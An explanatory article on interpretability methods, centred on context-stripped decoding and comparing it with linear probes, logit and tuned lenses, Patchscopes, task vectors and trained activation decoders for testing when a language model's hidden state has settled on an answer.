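# Context-stripped decoding: testing whether a language model has settled on an answer from its hidden states

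## Hidden states and the question of when an answer is settled

Context-stripped decoding (CSD) tests whether a language model, partway through its computation, already has what it needs to give an answer. An investigator runs the model on a prompt containing a problem and a question about it, and copies one of the vectors the model computes along the way. The investigator then puts that vector into a second run whose prompt has the question but not the problem, lets the rest of the model finish, and checks whether the right answer comes out. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) introduced the name in *From Brewing to Resolution*, a preprint on how language models work out the results of short Python programs. The program is the "context" that the second prompt lacks. The preprint appeared in June 2026, and they have since revised and retitled it. Most of the evidence on CSD still comes from this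 preprint, which covers sixteen models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and programs whose result is a single digit.

### What happens between the prompt and the answer

The models in the preprint are decoder-only transformers: networks that take in a text and put out a probability for every possible next piece of it. These pieces are tokens (a word, part of a word, a digit, a punctuation mark), and each token in the prompt occupies one position. A short program in the style of the preprint's loop tests will do as an example:

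```
def advance(times):
    a, b = 3, 4
    for _ in range(times):
        a, b = b, a + 1
    return a

result = advance(4)
# The value of result is "
```

Each pass through the loop replaces the pair (a, b) with (b, a + 1). So (3, 4) becomes (4, 4), then (4, 5), (5, 5) and (5, 6), and the function returns 5. The prompt stops just after an opening quotation mark, so the next token has to be the answer. The model cannot write out intermediate steps, so any tracking of a and b has to happen in a single run through its layers.

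A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. The vector at one position after one layer is a hidden state. The largest GPT-2, used in some of the early work, has 48 layers and hidden states of 1,600 numbers. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the preprint's main model, has 28 layers. The hidden states form a grid, with positions running from left to right and layers from bottom to top.

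A layer does not overwrite the state below it but adds to it:

$$h^{\ell} = h^{\ell-1} + a^{\ell} + m^{\ell}$$

Here $h^{\ell}$ is the state after layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ is the contribution of the layer's attention, and $m^{\ell}$ is the contribution of its multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network inside the layer. The MLP works only on the vector at its own position. Attention takes a weighted mixture of information from the states at its own and earlier positions only, with weights that depend on those states. Because only attention moves information between positions, everything the state at the quotation mark contains about the loop must have arrived through attention. Attention can bring more information from the program to this last position in every remaining layer.

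After the top layer the model normalises the state at the last position and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The resulting scores are the logits. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the model has followed the program correctly, the token 5 has the highest logit.

None of this determines where in the grid the 5 first appears. Halfway through the layers, the state at the quotation mark may already encode the 5. Or it may encode only that a digit comes next, while the value of `a` is stored at a position inside the program until attention in a later layer copies it over. The model outputs 5 in both cases, so telling them apart requires looking at the intermediate states.

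### Probes and lenses

A linear probe is a linear classifier that the investigator trains, from outside the model, to predict the answer from a hidden state. Chen and colleagues fit a separate one for each layer. They run the model on many programs with known results, store the state at the last position, and fit

$$\mathrm{softmax}(W_{\ell} h^{\ell} + b_{\ell})$$

where $W_{\ell}$ has eleven rows, one for each digit and one for results that are not a single digit. They then score the classifier on programs outside its training set. Since it can only weigh and add the numbers in the state, it has little scope for doing the loop's arithmetic itself. If it picks out the 5 reliably, the state must already separate programs that return 5 from the others. Alain and Bengio introduced the technique in 2016, for image classifiers, and researchers have disputed ever since what a successful probe shows,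 because it may pick up information for which the model has no use.

The logit lens needs no training. The blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, took states from the middle of GPT-2 and applied the model's own unembedding to them as though they had come from the top. In a full run the logits depend on the state at layer $\ell$ plus everything that the later layers add to it, and the lens sets those additions to zero:

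$$\text{full run: } W_U\,\mathrm{LN}\Big(h^{\ell} + \sum_{j>\ell}(a^{j}+m^{j})\Big) \qquad\qquad \text{logit lens: } W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h^{\ell})$$

($\mathrm{LN}$ is the final normalisation and $W_U$ the unembedding.) In GPT-2, the lowest layers often gave nonsense or shallow guesses, the middle layers gave a fairly good guess, and the upper layers refined it. After "an aut", for instance, an early guess was "oreceptor", which later layers replaced with the correct "oregressive". Sometimes the correct word emerged much later. In a text that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma", the second "plasma" became the leading candidate only in the very last layers, although the first was already in the prompt. nostalgebraist's explanation was that the model keeps a representation of the word elsewhere and retrieves it at the end.

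The lens works to the extent that all layers use the same coordinates. They tend to do so because each layer adds to the state below, but this isn't guaranteed. nostalgebraist pointed out that a model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute exactly the same function as GPT-2, but the lens would produce gibberish.

Something of the kind turned up in practice. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that for the models BLOOM and OPT-125M the lens's top candidate in more than half the layers was often just the input token. In GPT-Neo-2.7B the lens systematically favoured some words over others. Its average output diverged from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits at most layers, where the corresponding gap between the final outputs of a small and a large model of the Pythia family was 0.0068 bits. Their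 remedy, the tuned lens, first passes the state through a learned linear map and shift for its layer:

$$\text{tuned lens: } W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(A_{\ell} h^{\ell} + b_{\ell})$$

They trained $A_{\ell}$ and $b_{\ell}$ to reproduce the model's final output distribution, so the tuned lens learns from the model's own predictions, right or wrong. A linear probe is trained on the correct answers instead, so it can answer correctly when the model does not. On models of up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens was less biased than the logit lens and predicted text better. The directions in the hidden state that most affected the tuned lens's predictions also tended to have a disproportionate effect on the model's output.

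These results are now old, but researchers, including Chen and colleagues, still use the logit lens. The probe and both lenses stop the model at a chosen layer and replace the remaining layers with the investigator's own short calculation. Halfway through Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, this omits fourteen layers of attention and MLPs. The substitution can mislead. A probe may recover a digit that the omitted layers could not have decoded, and a lens may fail to decode the right digit from a state from which those layers would have produced it.

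### Four meanings of "settled"

The statement that a model "has settled on its answer" by some layer can mean at least four things:

- The answer is extractable: some readout can recover it from the state.
- The state is sufficient: the model can get from it to the answer without reading the problem again.
- The answer is stable: later layers do not change it.
- The state is causal: it brings about the output, so that a different state would have led to a different output.

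An answer can be extractable long before the state is sufficient. Some of Chen and colleagues' programs merely hand a value along through functions or containers. On these, averaged over the sixteen models, a linear probe first gave the right digit at about 10 percent of the model's depth, while the probe and CSD first gave it together at about 52 percent. (The joint result could not have come first, since it includes the probe's, but nothing in the definitions makes the gap this wide.)

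*Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of Pythia models during training, gives a geometric reason why a probe and a model's readout can disagree. When the model chooses between two tokens, its output depends only on the difference between their rows in the unembedding, while a probe can learn any direction that separates the labels. Early in Pythia-6.9B's training, a probe could detect from the hidden state whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural before the model's output reflected it.

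A state could also be sufficient without the answer being extractable from it, at least in principle. For example, a state that encoded the pair (4, 4) and the fact that three updates remain would not yet contain the answer, but the remaining layers might be able to finish the calculation without further access to the program.

A sufficient state also does not guarantee a stable answer. In 35.6 percent of the preprint's arithmetic programs for which the probe succeeded at one or more layers, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B reached a state from which both the probe and CSD gave the right digit, but then output a wrong token.

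Conversely, an answer can be stable across layers without depending on the problem. When Chen and colleagues gave their models the question line with no program above it, the models strongly favoured the digit 1. If a program's result is 1, that digit could therefore rank first at every layer, even where the hidden state contains no information about the result.

Stability also concerns only the next token, which in the example program is the answer but in longer texts usually isn't. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, looked at written reasoning in which Qwen3.5-4B named a wrong candidate before arriving at the right one. Just before the wrong name, from layer 20 up to the last layer, their probes recovered the upcoming name with 91 to 97 percent accuracy and the eventual answer at close to chance. (With another model, task and probe they found the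 eventual answer the easier of the two to read, so the result does not hold everywhere.)

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a clear toy example in which the correct label can be extracted from a model's state but has no effect on which answer the model gives. Let the state $Z$ equal the correct label, 0 or 1, and let the model give class zero the logit 0 and class one the logit $Z - 2$. A probe on the state is always right, but the model always answers "zero" because $Z - 2$ is negative for both labels.

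Liang, Jin and Pan's *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) found a trained counterpart in small looped transformers, which apply the same few layers repeatedly. The models had to start from one entity in a network of facts and follow a list of relations to another. When a model had just computed an intermediate entity, its state supported the next step with a score of 0.650. After further passes through the layers, the logit lens still recovered the entity 96.9 percent of the time, but that score had dropped to 0.038.

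In the same models, a hidden state can affect the answer without being sufficient to determine it. On routes of fourteen steps, Liang and colleagues replaced the state at the fifth step with one from a run that had started elsewhere. In 73.4 percent of 64 cases, the final output changed to the answer that the substituted entity leads to, but the model still needed the other nine relations to get there.

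Chen and colleagues designed CSD to test whether a hidden state is sufficient to produce the answer. An ordinary run cannot test this, because the model can attend to the program up to the last layer, so a correct 5 may come entirely from a late reading, as GPT-2's second "plasma" apparently did. CSD copies the state into a prompt that contains only the line `# The value of result is "`, so the remaining layers cannot read the program. If the model still outputs 5, the answer must come from the copied state and the remaining layers' processing of it, or from a preference for 5 that the question line creates by itself.

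## How a hidden state is decoded without its original context

Every prompt in the preprint consists of a program, $C$, and below it a comment line, $Q$, that asks for the value of one variable. The full prompt $[C; Q]$ is the source prompt, and the model's forward pass on it is the source run. The target prompt is $Q$ alone, and a forward pass on it is a target run. Patching means replacing a state in one run with a state from another.

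### The procedure

For each program, Chen and colleagues do the following:

1. Run the full prompt once. After every layer, store the hidden state at the last position, which is the opening quotation mark.
2. Run the question line on its own and store the logits.
3. Run the question line again, up to and including some layer $\ell$. Overwrite the state at its last position with the stored state from the same layer of the source run.
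4. Let the remaining layers run, then normalise the last state and apply the unembedding as usual.
5. Subtract the logits from step 2, so that the question line's own preferences don't count in the state's favour (this is baseline subtraction). Take the highest-scoring answer and compare it with the value that Python returns.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for every layer.

None of these steps trains anything or changes the model's weights.

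To write the transfer as a formula, number the layers from 0 to $L-1$. Let $h_i^{\ell}$ be the state at position $i$ after layer $\ell$ in the source run, which has $n$ positions, and let $q_i^{\ell}$ be the same for the target run, which has $m$. $F_{>\ell}$ stands for all the layers above $\ell$ together, and gives the final state at the last position. Then

$$\text{full run: } z = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}\big(F_{>\ell}(h_1^{\ell},\dots,h_{n-1}^{\ell},\,h_n^{\ell})\big)$$

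$$\text{CSD: } z_{\text{patch}}^{\ell} = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}\big(F_{>\ell}(q_1^{\ell},\dots,q_{m-1}^{\ell},\,h_n^{\ell})\big)$$

Both lines have the same layers and the same last vector, $h_n^{\ell}$. They differ in the vectors that accompany it, which come from the program and the question in the full run and from the question alone in CSD. (The logit lens, by comparison, drops $F_{>\ell}$ altogether.)

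At the last layer, $\ell = L-1$, no layers remain, so the two lines give the same result and the patched logits are the model's own output. CSD can disagree with the model here only because of what happens to the logits afterwards, such as baseline subtraction. Yet Chen and colleagues found frequent disagreement. Among programs that the model answered correctly but for which the linear probe and CSD never gave the right digit at the same layer, CSD at the last layer gave the right digit only 28.4 percent of the time. They take the gap as a sign that the model sometimes needs the program in view to answer correctly, or reaches the answer in a way that CSD can't replicate. That may well be true at earlier layers. But if their code follows the formula, it can't explain a gap at the last layer, where the copied state already contains everything the context will contribute, so the scoring seems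 the likelier cause there.

A model with $L$ layers needs $L+1$ target runs per program, one for each layer and one for the baseline. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B has 28 layers, so it needs 29 target runs, plus a single source run that supplies all the states. CUE-Bench, the collection of test programs that Chen and colleagues built, has six families of 4,050 programs each, so this model needs about 705,000 target runs. Each run takes little compute because the question line is only about seven tokens long. Most of that computation is also the same across a program's target runs. Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the states before the patched position are the same whichever layer the investigator patches, and an efficient implementation could compute them once.

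### One program from start to finish

Chen and colleagues illustrate the hardest setting for loops in CUE-Bench with a variant of the earlier loop program that takes its starting values as arguments. The call `step(4, 3, 4)` starts from 3 and 4, runs `a, b = b, a + 1` four times, and returns `a`. The answer is again 5. No 5 appears in the prompt, so the model can't get the answer by copying a digit. The stripped prompt keeps only the last line, `# The value of result is "`, which has no correct answer on its own because `result` could be anything.

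Suppose the investigator copies the state after layer 13 of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which leaves layers 14 to 27. In layer 14, attention at the quotation mark forms a query (a vector that determines what to look for) from the copied state and compares it with the key at every position up to and including its own. In the full run, the query might match a position in `return a` or in the call `step(4, 3, 4)`, and attention would bring in a value from there. In the target run, those positions don't exist. The attention weights must still add up to one, so the weight that would have gone to the program goes to the question line instead. The layer's MLP then processes the vector at the quotation mark, as it does in any run, and the result goes to layer 15.

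If the state after layer 13 encodes the 5 in a form the later layers can use, the model outputs 5. If the state encodes only that a digit comes next, the output depends on the question line alone, which usually leads these models to output 1.

The model loses more than the program text:

| What attention at the quotation mark can use above layer $\ell$ | Full run | Target run |
|---|---|---|
| States at the program's tokens | Yes | No, the tokens are absent |
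| States at the earlier tokens of the question line | Yes, including anything they took from the program | Yes, but the model computed them without the program |
| The state at the quotation mark itself | Yes | Yes, starting from the copied state |

As the middle row shows, the states of the words `result` and `is` can also take in information from the program in the full prompt, because they come after it. For example, the model might work out the 5 at `result` by layer 13 but not move it to the quotation mark until layer 20. CSD would then fail at layer 13 even though the model already had the answer a couple of tokens earlier.

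### Why the transfer works this way

CSD inserts the copied state at the layer it came from. Each layer has learned to process the output of the layer below, and as the trouble with the logit lens on some models showed, states from different layers don't always share the same coordinates. Matching the layers avoids that problem and keeps the amount of computation the same. A state from layer 13 passes through fourteen more layers, as it would have in the source run. Patchscopes, the more general framework CSD is based on, also allows the state to be inserted lower down, for example after layer 5. The model would then have eight additional layers to process it, so a correct answer would no longer show that the original fourteen were enough.

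Matching layers alone doesn't test whether a hidden state is sufficient to produce the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) also matches layers when it copies states from step-by-step reasoning into a run that asks only for the answer. The two prompts differ only in their system instruction, so the target prompt still contains the problem, and the model can still read it after the transfer. If the answer changes from wrong to right, the state must have helped, but it may not have been sufficient.

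CSD replaces the hidden state only at the last position because the output comes from there. Copying states from inside the program as well would carry over the values of `a` and `b`, and the model could still access the program through attention, which CSD is meant to prevent. Because it copies only the last position, CSD misses an answer stored anywhere else, as in the example with the word `result`.

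A failed decoding is also weak evidence because the state may contain the information, but not prominently enough to steer what the model generates. *Future Lens* (2023), an earlier method for reading upcoming tokens from one hidden state, transplants the state into a run on the unrelated prompt "Tell me something about". To address this problem, it replaces that prompt with one trained to draw the information out. Chen and colleagues use a fixed question line instead. A trained prompt would probably recover more, but it would be harder to tell how much the model could have decoded without it.

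The question line is kept because the remaining layers need some indication of what to do with the state. It repeats the end of the source prompt word for word, so it gives them the same cue they would have had there, and it stops where a value has to follow. After a generic prompt, the model might start a sentence instead of giving a digit, even if the state contained the answer. The disadvantage is that the question line by itself makes certain digits more likely, which is why the procedure includes step 5.

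The transfer also moves the state to a different position. The quotation mark is several dozen tokens into the full prompt but only about seven tokens into the stripped one. Chen and colleagues don't correct for this, and mostly don't need to, because the models they tested use rotary position embeddings. These rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so the match between the two depends on how far apart they are. The distance from the quotation mark to `result` is the same in both prompts. But the state may have picked up some trace of the longer prompt in the layers before the transfer, and that trace would be carried into the stripped prompt.

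Finally, every answer is a single digit, so the investigator can check the decoding from one token. Models that split numbers into digits would need two tokens for an answer such as 15. After the 1, the model would have to produce the 5 from a new position, where the investigator has inserted nothing. If it got the second digit wrong, the investigator could not tell whether the copied state lacked that digit or the new position failed to retrieve it.

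The program that generates CUE-Bench runs every candidate and discards those whose result falls outside 0 to 9. Where a task involves multiplication, it draws the multipliers from 0 to 3. With only ten possible answers, a blind guess would be right about one time in ten. In some families, consistently favouring certain digits does better than that because the answers aren't evenly spread. Results of the loop programs cluster between 3 and 6, and those of the programs with conditions lean towards 0 and 1.

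### A sufficient state need not contain a finished answer

Even if the copied state from layer 13 leads to a 5 and this isn't a lucky guess, the layers above 13 may have done some of the calculation.

The loop shows how that could happen. Each pass stores `a + 1` in `b`, and the next pass moves it into `a`, so `a` rises by 1 every two passes. After two of the four passes, `a` is 4. The state at the quotation mark could therefore encode "4, and add 1", and an MLP in a later layer could do the addition. An MLP uses only the vector at its own position, so it can do this just as well without the program.

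A toy model makes the point exact. Give each digit $d$ a direction $u_d$ in the hidden state, and let that direction also be the digit's row in the unembedding. Let one more direction, $v$, stand for "add 1". All of them have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. Now compare two states after layer 13:

$$\text{finished: } h = u_5 \qquad\qquad \text{unfinished: } h = u_4 + v$$

Suppose a later MLP contains a unit that computes

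$$r = \max\big(0,\;(u_4 + v)\cdot h - 1\big)$$

and adds $r\,(u_5 - u_4)$ to the state. For the finished state $r$ is 0, and the state remains $u_5$. For the unfinished one $r$ is 1, and the state becomes $u_5 + v$. In both cases the 5 ends up with a logit of 1 and every other digit with 0. (A state containing only $u_4$ also gives $r = 0$, so the model still answers 4 when there is nothing to add.)

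CSD gives the right answer for both states, so its success shows that the model needed no more information from the program after layer 13, but not that the model had finished the calculation by then. In the unfinished case, a logit lens at layer 13 would have returned 4.

Chen and colleagues have some evidence that late MLPs do such work in a real model, from programs of this type, with two variables that update each other. They compared the loop with an unrolled version, which writes out the same line once for every pass. In 107 matched pairs on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the two versions stayed close through layer 21. From layer 22 on, the model favoured the correct digit more in the loop version than in the unrolled one, by a growing margin, and the MLPs accounted for the advantage. They then took 70 pairs in which the model got the unrolled version wrong, and replaced the unrolled version's MLP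 outputs at layers 25 and 26 with those from the loop version. This closed 82.6 percent of the gap in the correct digit's logit and corrected 18.6 percent of the wrong outputs.

So late MLPs contribute to the answer here, but the experiment doesn't show how. Either an MLP that completes 4 + 1 or one that strengthens a 5 already present in the state would produce this pattern.

Chen and colleagues narrow the gap by counting a state as ready only if the linear probe for that layer also identifies the right digit. How much this helps depends on the program.

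One of the simplest programs defines a function `process(x)` that returns its argument unchanged, then calls `process(7)`. The later layers have no arithmetic to finish. The state could contain a pointer to the 7's position in the program instead of the 7 itself, but CSD removes the program, so the pointer would be useless. If CSD recovers the 7, then barring luck the state must have contained it in some form.

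The probe adds a good deal when a program contains a condition. Another of the programs calls `classify(55)`, which returns 7 if the argument is at least 42 and otherwise 3. An unfinished state might contain both candidates and the fact that the condition holds, with a later MLP choosing between them. CSD could succeed on such a state, but a linear probe could not make that choice reliably. If the state stores the three pieces separately, changing the condition from false to true adds a fixed amount to each digit's score, whichever branch the digit belongs to. That change would have to favour 7 over 3 when 7 is in the first branch, and 3 over 7 when the two are swapped, which no single set of weights can do.

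A probe's accuracy across many such programs is therefore good evidence that the model has already made the choice. A correct result on a single program is weaker evidence, because even a poor probe is sometimes right. This matters because the classification of states as ready is made separately for each program.

The requirement helps least with addition. A linear probe can only weigh and add, but adding is all that is left to do in the loop example. Let $x$ be the value that the state holds and $k$ the amount still to add, and let the probe give each digit $d$ the score

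$$s_d = 2d\,(x + k) - d^2 = (x+k)^2 - (x + k - d)^2$$

The first form is linear in $x$ and $k$, so a linear probe can compute it from any state that represents the two numbers linearly. The second form shows that the score is highest when $d = x + k$. For "4, and add 1", the digits 4, 5 and 6 score 24, 25 and 24. A state that already holds the 5, with nothing to add, gives the same scores. In the toy model, the probe and CSD would both return 5 for both states, so the state that still needs an addition would count as ready.

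A linear probe could have these weights, though training may not find them. To tell the two states apart, an investigator would have to look for the 4, for example with another probe trained on the intermediate values of `a`. Finding the 4 wouldn't be conclusive, because the model could keep the old value after computing the new one. The investigator would also need to check whether the addition depends on the later MLPs.

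Chen and colleagues have changed how they describe their results between versions. They posted the preprint on 16 June 2026 as *From Brewing to Resolution*, kept that title in a second version of 26 August, and changed it in a later revision. Under the original title, they called an answer "self-decodable" once the model's own remaining layers could produce it from the copied state, which is a fair name for what CSD tests. They also concluded that a transformer's depth serves two separable functions, first computing the answer and then reformatting it into self-decodable form. That conclusion goes further than the method supports, because it assumes that the calculation is over when the linear probe first succeeds, and for sums the probe may be doing the last step itself.

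The revision more cautiously describes the first layer where the probe and CSD are both correct as a transition in how well the remaining computation can use the state. This leaves open whether that computation includes any arithmetic.

The probes' mean accuracy also differs between versions: it is 80.09 percent in the August text and 98.86 percent in earlier ones. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to weaker models, an additional and harder family of programs, and probably a change from each probe's best layer to an average over all layers. But 80.09 percent is described elsewhere in the August text as a best-layer figure, so comparing numbers across versions is risky even where they seem to measure the same thing.

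## Other methods that let a model decode its own hidden states

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, January 2024) introduced a general way of reading hidden states, in which a language model can express the contents of a hidden state in text when the state is inserted into a suitable prompt. CSD is a special case of this method. Several related methods use other prompts, and some train the decoding model. They differ from CSD in what they withhold from the decoding model and what they ask it for, and both choices affect what a correct answer shows.

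### The general scheme

A Patchscope starts with a state $h_i^{\ell}$ from a source run, in which model $\mathcal{M}$ processes prompt $S$. The investigator chooses the position $i$ and the layer $\ell$. For the target run there are five more choices: a prompt $T$, a position $i^*$, a layer $\ell^*$, a model $\mathcal{M}^*$ (the same one or another) and a mapping $f$ that may transform the state on the way. The target run's own state $\bar{h}$ then gives way to the copied one,

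$$\bar{h}_{i^*}^{\ell^*} \leftarrow f(h_i^{\ell}),$$

and the layers above $\ell^*$ run as usual. These settings give CSD:

- **Source:** the program and the question line, $S = [C; Q]$, at the last position and any layer $\ell$.
- **Target:** the question line alone, $T = Q$, at the last position, with $\ell^* = \ell$, $\mathcal{M}^* = \mathcal{M}$ and no transformation of the state.

Baseline subtraction and the comparison with Python's result are additions to this scheme. The logit lens also fits the scheme. It inserts the state at the last layer, so no further layers process it. The tuned lens adds a learned function $f$.

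Ghandeharioun and colleagues note that once the state is in the target run, nothing more from the source prompt can reach that run. But the layers above can add information of their own, so the state may not have stored everything that is decoded from it.

Patchscopes tests whether a model can extract attributes from a hidden state. For example, it takes the state at "States" from a sentence that mentions the United States, inserts it at the "x" in "The largest city in x", and checks whether New York City appears in the next 20 tokens. On GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, this method beat a linear probe on six of twelve kinds of attribute and did clearly worse on one. For the chief executives of companies, it was right 47.8 percent of the time, compared with 5.0 percent for the probe. However, the state for a company doesn't have to contain the executive's name, because the name may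 come from the weights of the layers above the insertion. The comparison also favored the Patchscope, which was counted as correct if any choice of target layer produced the answer. The probe had a single guess and, for half of the attributes, fewer than 40 examples for training and testing together.

The evidence is better where the information can hardly come from anywhere but the source prompt. In one example, the investigators took the state at the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales" and had Vicuna-13B describe it. From layers 1 and 2 they got "Country in the United Kingdom", from layer 5 a title for the wife of the Prince of Wales, and from layer 6 Diana herself, with her dates. The token at this position is just "Wales", so attention must have brought in the rest one piece at a time. (Even here, a model that has got as far as "Princess of Wales" might guess Diana.)

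The same group used a Patchscope to help Vicuna-13B answer two-step questions, such as who runs the company that created Visual Basic Script. They selected 46 questions for which the model could answer each step correctly on its own. They copied the state at the end of "the company that created Visual Basic Script" into a run on "The current CEO of", so that the model processed each part of the question without the text of the other. This gave the right answer for 50 percent of the questions, against 19.57 percent when the model answered normally. In these cases, the copied state was therefore enough for the model to complete the second step without the text of the first. But a question counted as solved if any pair of source and target layers worked, and a 40-layer model has 1,600 such pairs. The 50 percent is therefore a best case, which a single fixed pair of layers might not reach.

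### Removing the worked examples

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, removed a different part of the prompt, the examples that show the model what task to do. Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a language model can pick up the task from the examples and answer "Yellow". They ran the model on "Corn →" alone and replaced the hidden state at the arrow with one from an earlier run, which had included the examples but ended with "Plum →" instead of "Corn →". The copied state could therefore carry the task but not the answer for corn.

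They tried this on 18 tasks, such as translating words, finding antonyms and naming capitals, with seven models of 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. They used separate data to pick the best layer for each model. The patched runs kept around 80 to 90 percent of the accuracy the models had with the examples in view. Without the patch, the bare query reached only 10 to 20 percent.

This clearly shows that a state can be sufficient to produce an answer without containing the finished answer. The run that supplied the state never mentioned corn, so the model must have computed "Yellow" after the transfer. CSD has no such safeguard, because its source run contains the problem whose answer it is meant to decode.

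Hendel and colleagues also left the examples in place and patched in the state for a conflicting task. When the examples turned verbs into the past tense and the patched state was for turning them into gerunds, the model produced the gerund 95 percent of the time. In two other pairs of tasks, it followed the patched state 77 and 78 percent of the time. From the patched layer on, the model evidently relied much more on the state than on the examples, although it could still read them. CSD can't show this for programs, because it only tests whether the model can do without the program, and a model that can do without it may still use it when it's there.

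*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a task vector as formed if the model does nearly as well with the vector as with the examples, and better than with neither. CSD doesn't compare its results with the full run. It scores each program against the correct digit, so it can succeed on a program that the model itself gets wrong. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that the vector is a linear combination of the examples. If so, the vector is closer to a compressed copy of the removed examples than to a conclusion drawn from them.

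### Asking for a description

In *SelfIE* (2024), Haozhe Chen, Carl Vondrick and Chengzhi Mao had a model explain its own hidden states in ordinary language. The advantage over a probe is that nobody has to list the possible answers in advance. They say the method can interpret "any concept at any complexity".

A comparison by another group suggests that this is optimistic. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026), in *LATENTQA*, told Llama-3-8B-Instruct to play one of 25 characters and then tried to identify the character from the hidden states at the user's messages. A decoder they had trained beat SelfIE by 76 percentage points on a mixed list of characters and by 77.3 points on a list of scientists, so SelfIE was right at most 24 percent of the time on either list. They attribute this to a mismatch in which the model receives states from its middle layers where it normally receives token embeddings,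 without having been trained to handle them. CSD avoids this particular mismatch by inserting each state at the layer it came from.

In *Superscopes*, Jacobi and Niv (2025) attribute some decoding failures to a weak signal, so they multiply a vector, mainly the output of a single MLP, by a factor $\alpha$ before patching it in. In their example, the MLP output at the token "Wales" in Diana's title decodes as "Tesla, Car Company" without amplification and as "Royalty Title of a Woman" with it. The second decoding fits because the state changes at this point from describing Wales to describing a British princess.

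The amplification probably works by reducing how much later layers alter the inserted vector. In the usual transformer design, attention and the MLP normalise their input, so multiplying the state by ten does not change what the next layer reads. But each later layer adds its own output to the state, and these additions are smaller relative to a vector ten times as long.

Such examples show that a vector can be meaningful even when its decoding is nonsensical. They are weaker evidence for any particular interpretation of a vector, because the software tries many values of $\alpha$ and selects one that gives a meaningful result. In CSD, amplification would also mean testing a state the model never had, so a correct digit would no longer show what the remaining layers could do with the original state.

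### Training the decoder

Pan and colleagues define LatentQA as the task of answering any question in ordinary language about a model's hidden states. They start with prompts such as "Imagine you are a pirate. What color is the sky?" and have another language model write questions and answers about how the assistant will behave. They then train a decoder, which is a copy of the target model, to answer each question ("How will the assistant speak?" "Like a pirate") from the target's hidden states instead of the prompt. For part of the training, they withhold the hidden states at the pirate instruction, because the decoder could otherwise read the instruction from them. The training set has 16,732 items.

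The trained decoder beat Patchscopes by 38.2 points and linear probes by 32.2, on average, across six kinds of attribute, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. The comparison with the probes is shaky because Pan and colleagues took the probe scores from the Patchscopes paper, which had measured them on GPT-J, but tested their own decoder on Llama 3.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended the approach to a wider mix of training tasks. ("Activation" here means a hidden state.) They report that their oracles match or exceed the best existing methods on tests in which an auditor must find out what someone has trained into a model.

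Training makes a decoder more capable but moves it away from what CSD measures. Pan and colleagues take states from layer 15 at many positions and insert them at the bottom of the decoder. The decoder can then process them with all the layers of an 8-billion-parameter model, whose weights have been adjusted for the task, while the original model had only its upper layers left. A correct answer shows that the information can be extracted, as with a linear probe, though by a far more powerful decoder. It doesn't show that the original model could have used the states in the same way.

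### Intermediate results behind rows of dots

In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) decoded calculations from a model's hidden states at meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, placed between a question and the model's answer. Adding filler helps some large models. It raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on small systems of equations from 31 to 61 percent, which suggests that the model uses the extra positions to calculate.

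To find out what the model calculates at the filler positions, the researchers applied the logit lens at each of them in the upper half of the layers. They subtracted the average over all examples, added up each token's scores, and gave the top 50 tokens to a second language model. This judge saw neither the prompt nor the output and had to name the values the first model had been working with. Claude Sonnet 4.6, as judge, named the hidden intermediate values for 82 to 94 percent of the questions that the first model answered correctly, depending on the task and on whether that model was DeepSeek V3 or Kimi K2. Without a judge, the values were among the top two tokens of the relevant kind in 35 to 85 percent of cases.

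The investigators withheld the prompt to keep the judge from solving the problem itself, but this only partly worked. One task asked for sums such as the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon. When the investigators replaced both true numbers in the list with random ones, the judge still named both true numbers in 39.2 percent of cases for DeepSeek V3 and 28.2 percent for Kimi K2. It must have inferred them from other tokens in the list, which included element names. The equations are the better test because they consist of nonsense variable names and random numbers. On those, DeepSeek V3's hidden value was among the top two numbers in 82.1 percent of cases without the judge and 82.6 percent with it, so the judge added almost nothing.

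The study also suggests that CSD could miss all the earlier stages of a computation because it copies only the last position. In the sums, the first number was clearest at the early dots and the second at later ones, and the total appeared only in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model got a sum wrong, both numbers were still there but the total was missing.

The contents of the dots also affect the output. On questions that require adding a given number to a remembered fact, the researchers replaced what attention reads at 100 dots with the corresponding data from another question. The other question's answer rose from about the 96th most likely token to the 11th, and the model output that answer in 13 percent of cases.

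### The decoder's own knowledge

A decoder may give the right answer because it already knows it, or because it can see or reconstruct the original prompt. The judge that worked out atomic numbers from the names of elements is one example of this problem. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tests for it in Patchscopes and the trained LatentQA decoder. The paper calls information "privileged" if an investigator can get it from a model's internal states but not from prompting alone.

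They first gave an untrained copy of the model the original text and the attribute questions from the earlier work, without the hidden states. With Llama 3, its average accuracy was 0.64, the same as that of the trained decoder, which had access to the states. Patchscopes reached 0.38. With Ministral, the text-only baseline did best. Accuracy on these questions therefore can't show that a decoder has found anything beyond the text.

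Next they trained a model to reconstruct the text from the states at layer 15, and had Llama 3 answer from the reconstruction. When the reconstruction model was given the states at all positions, this method worked about as well as the LatentQA decoder on most attributes. So a decoder could do well by recovering the prompt and then answering the question from what it learned in training.

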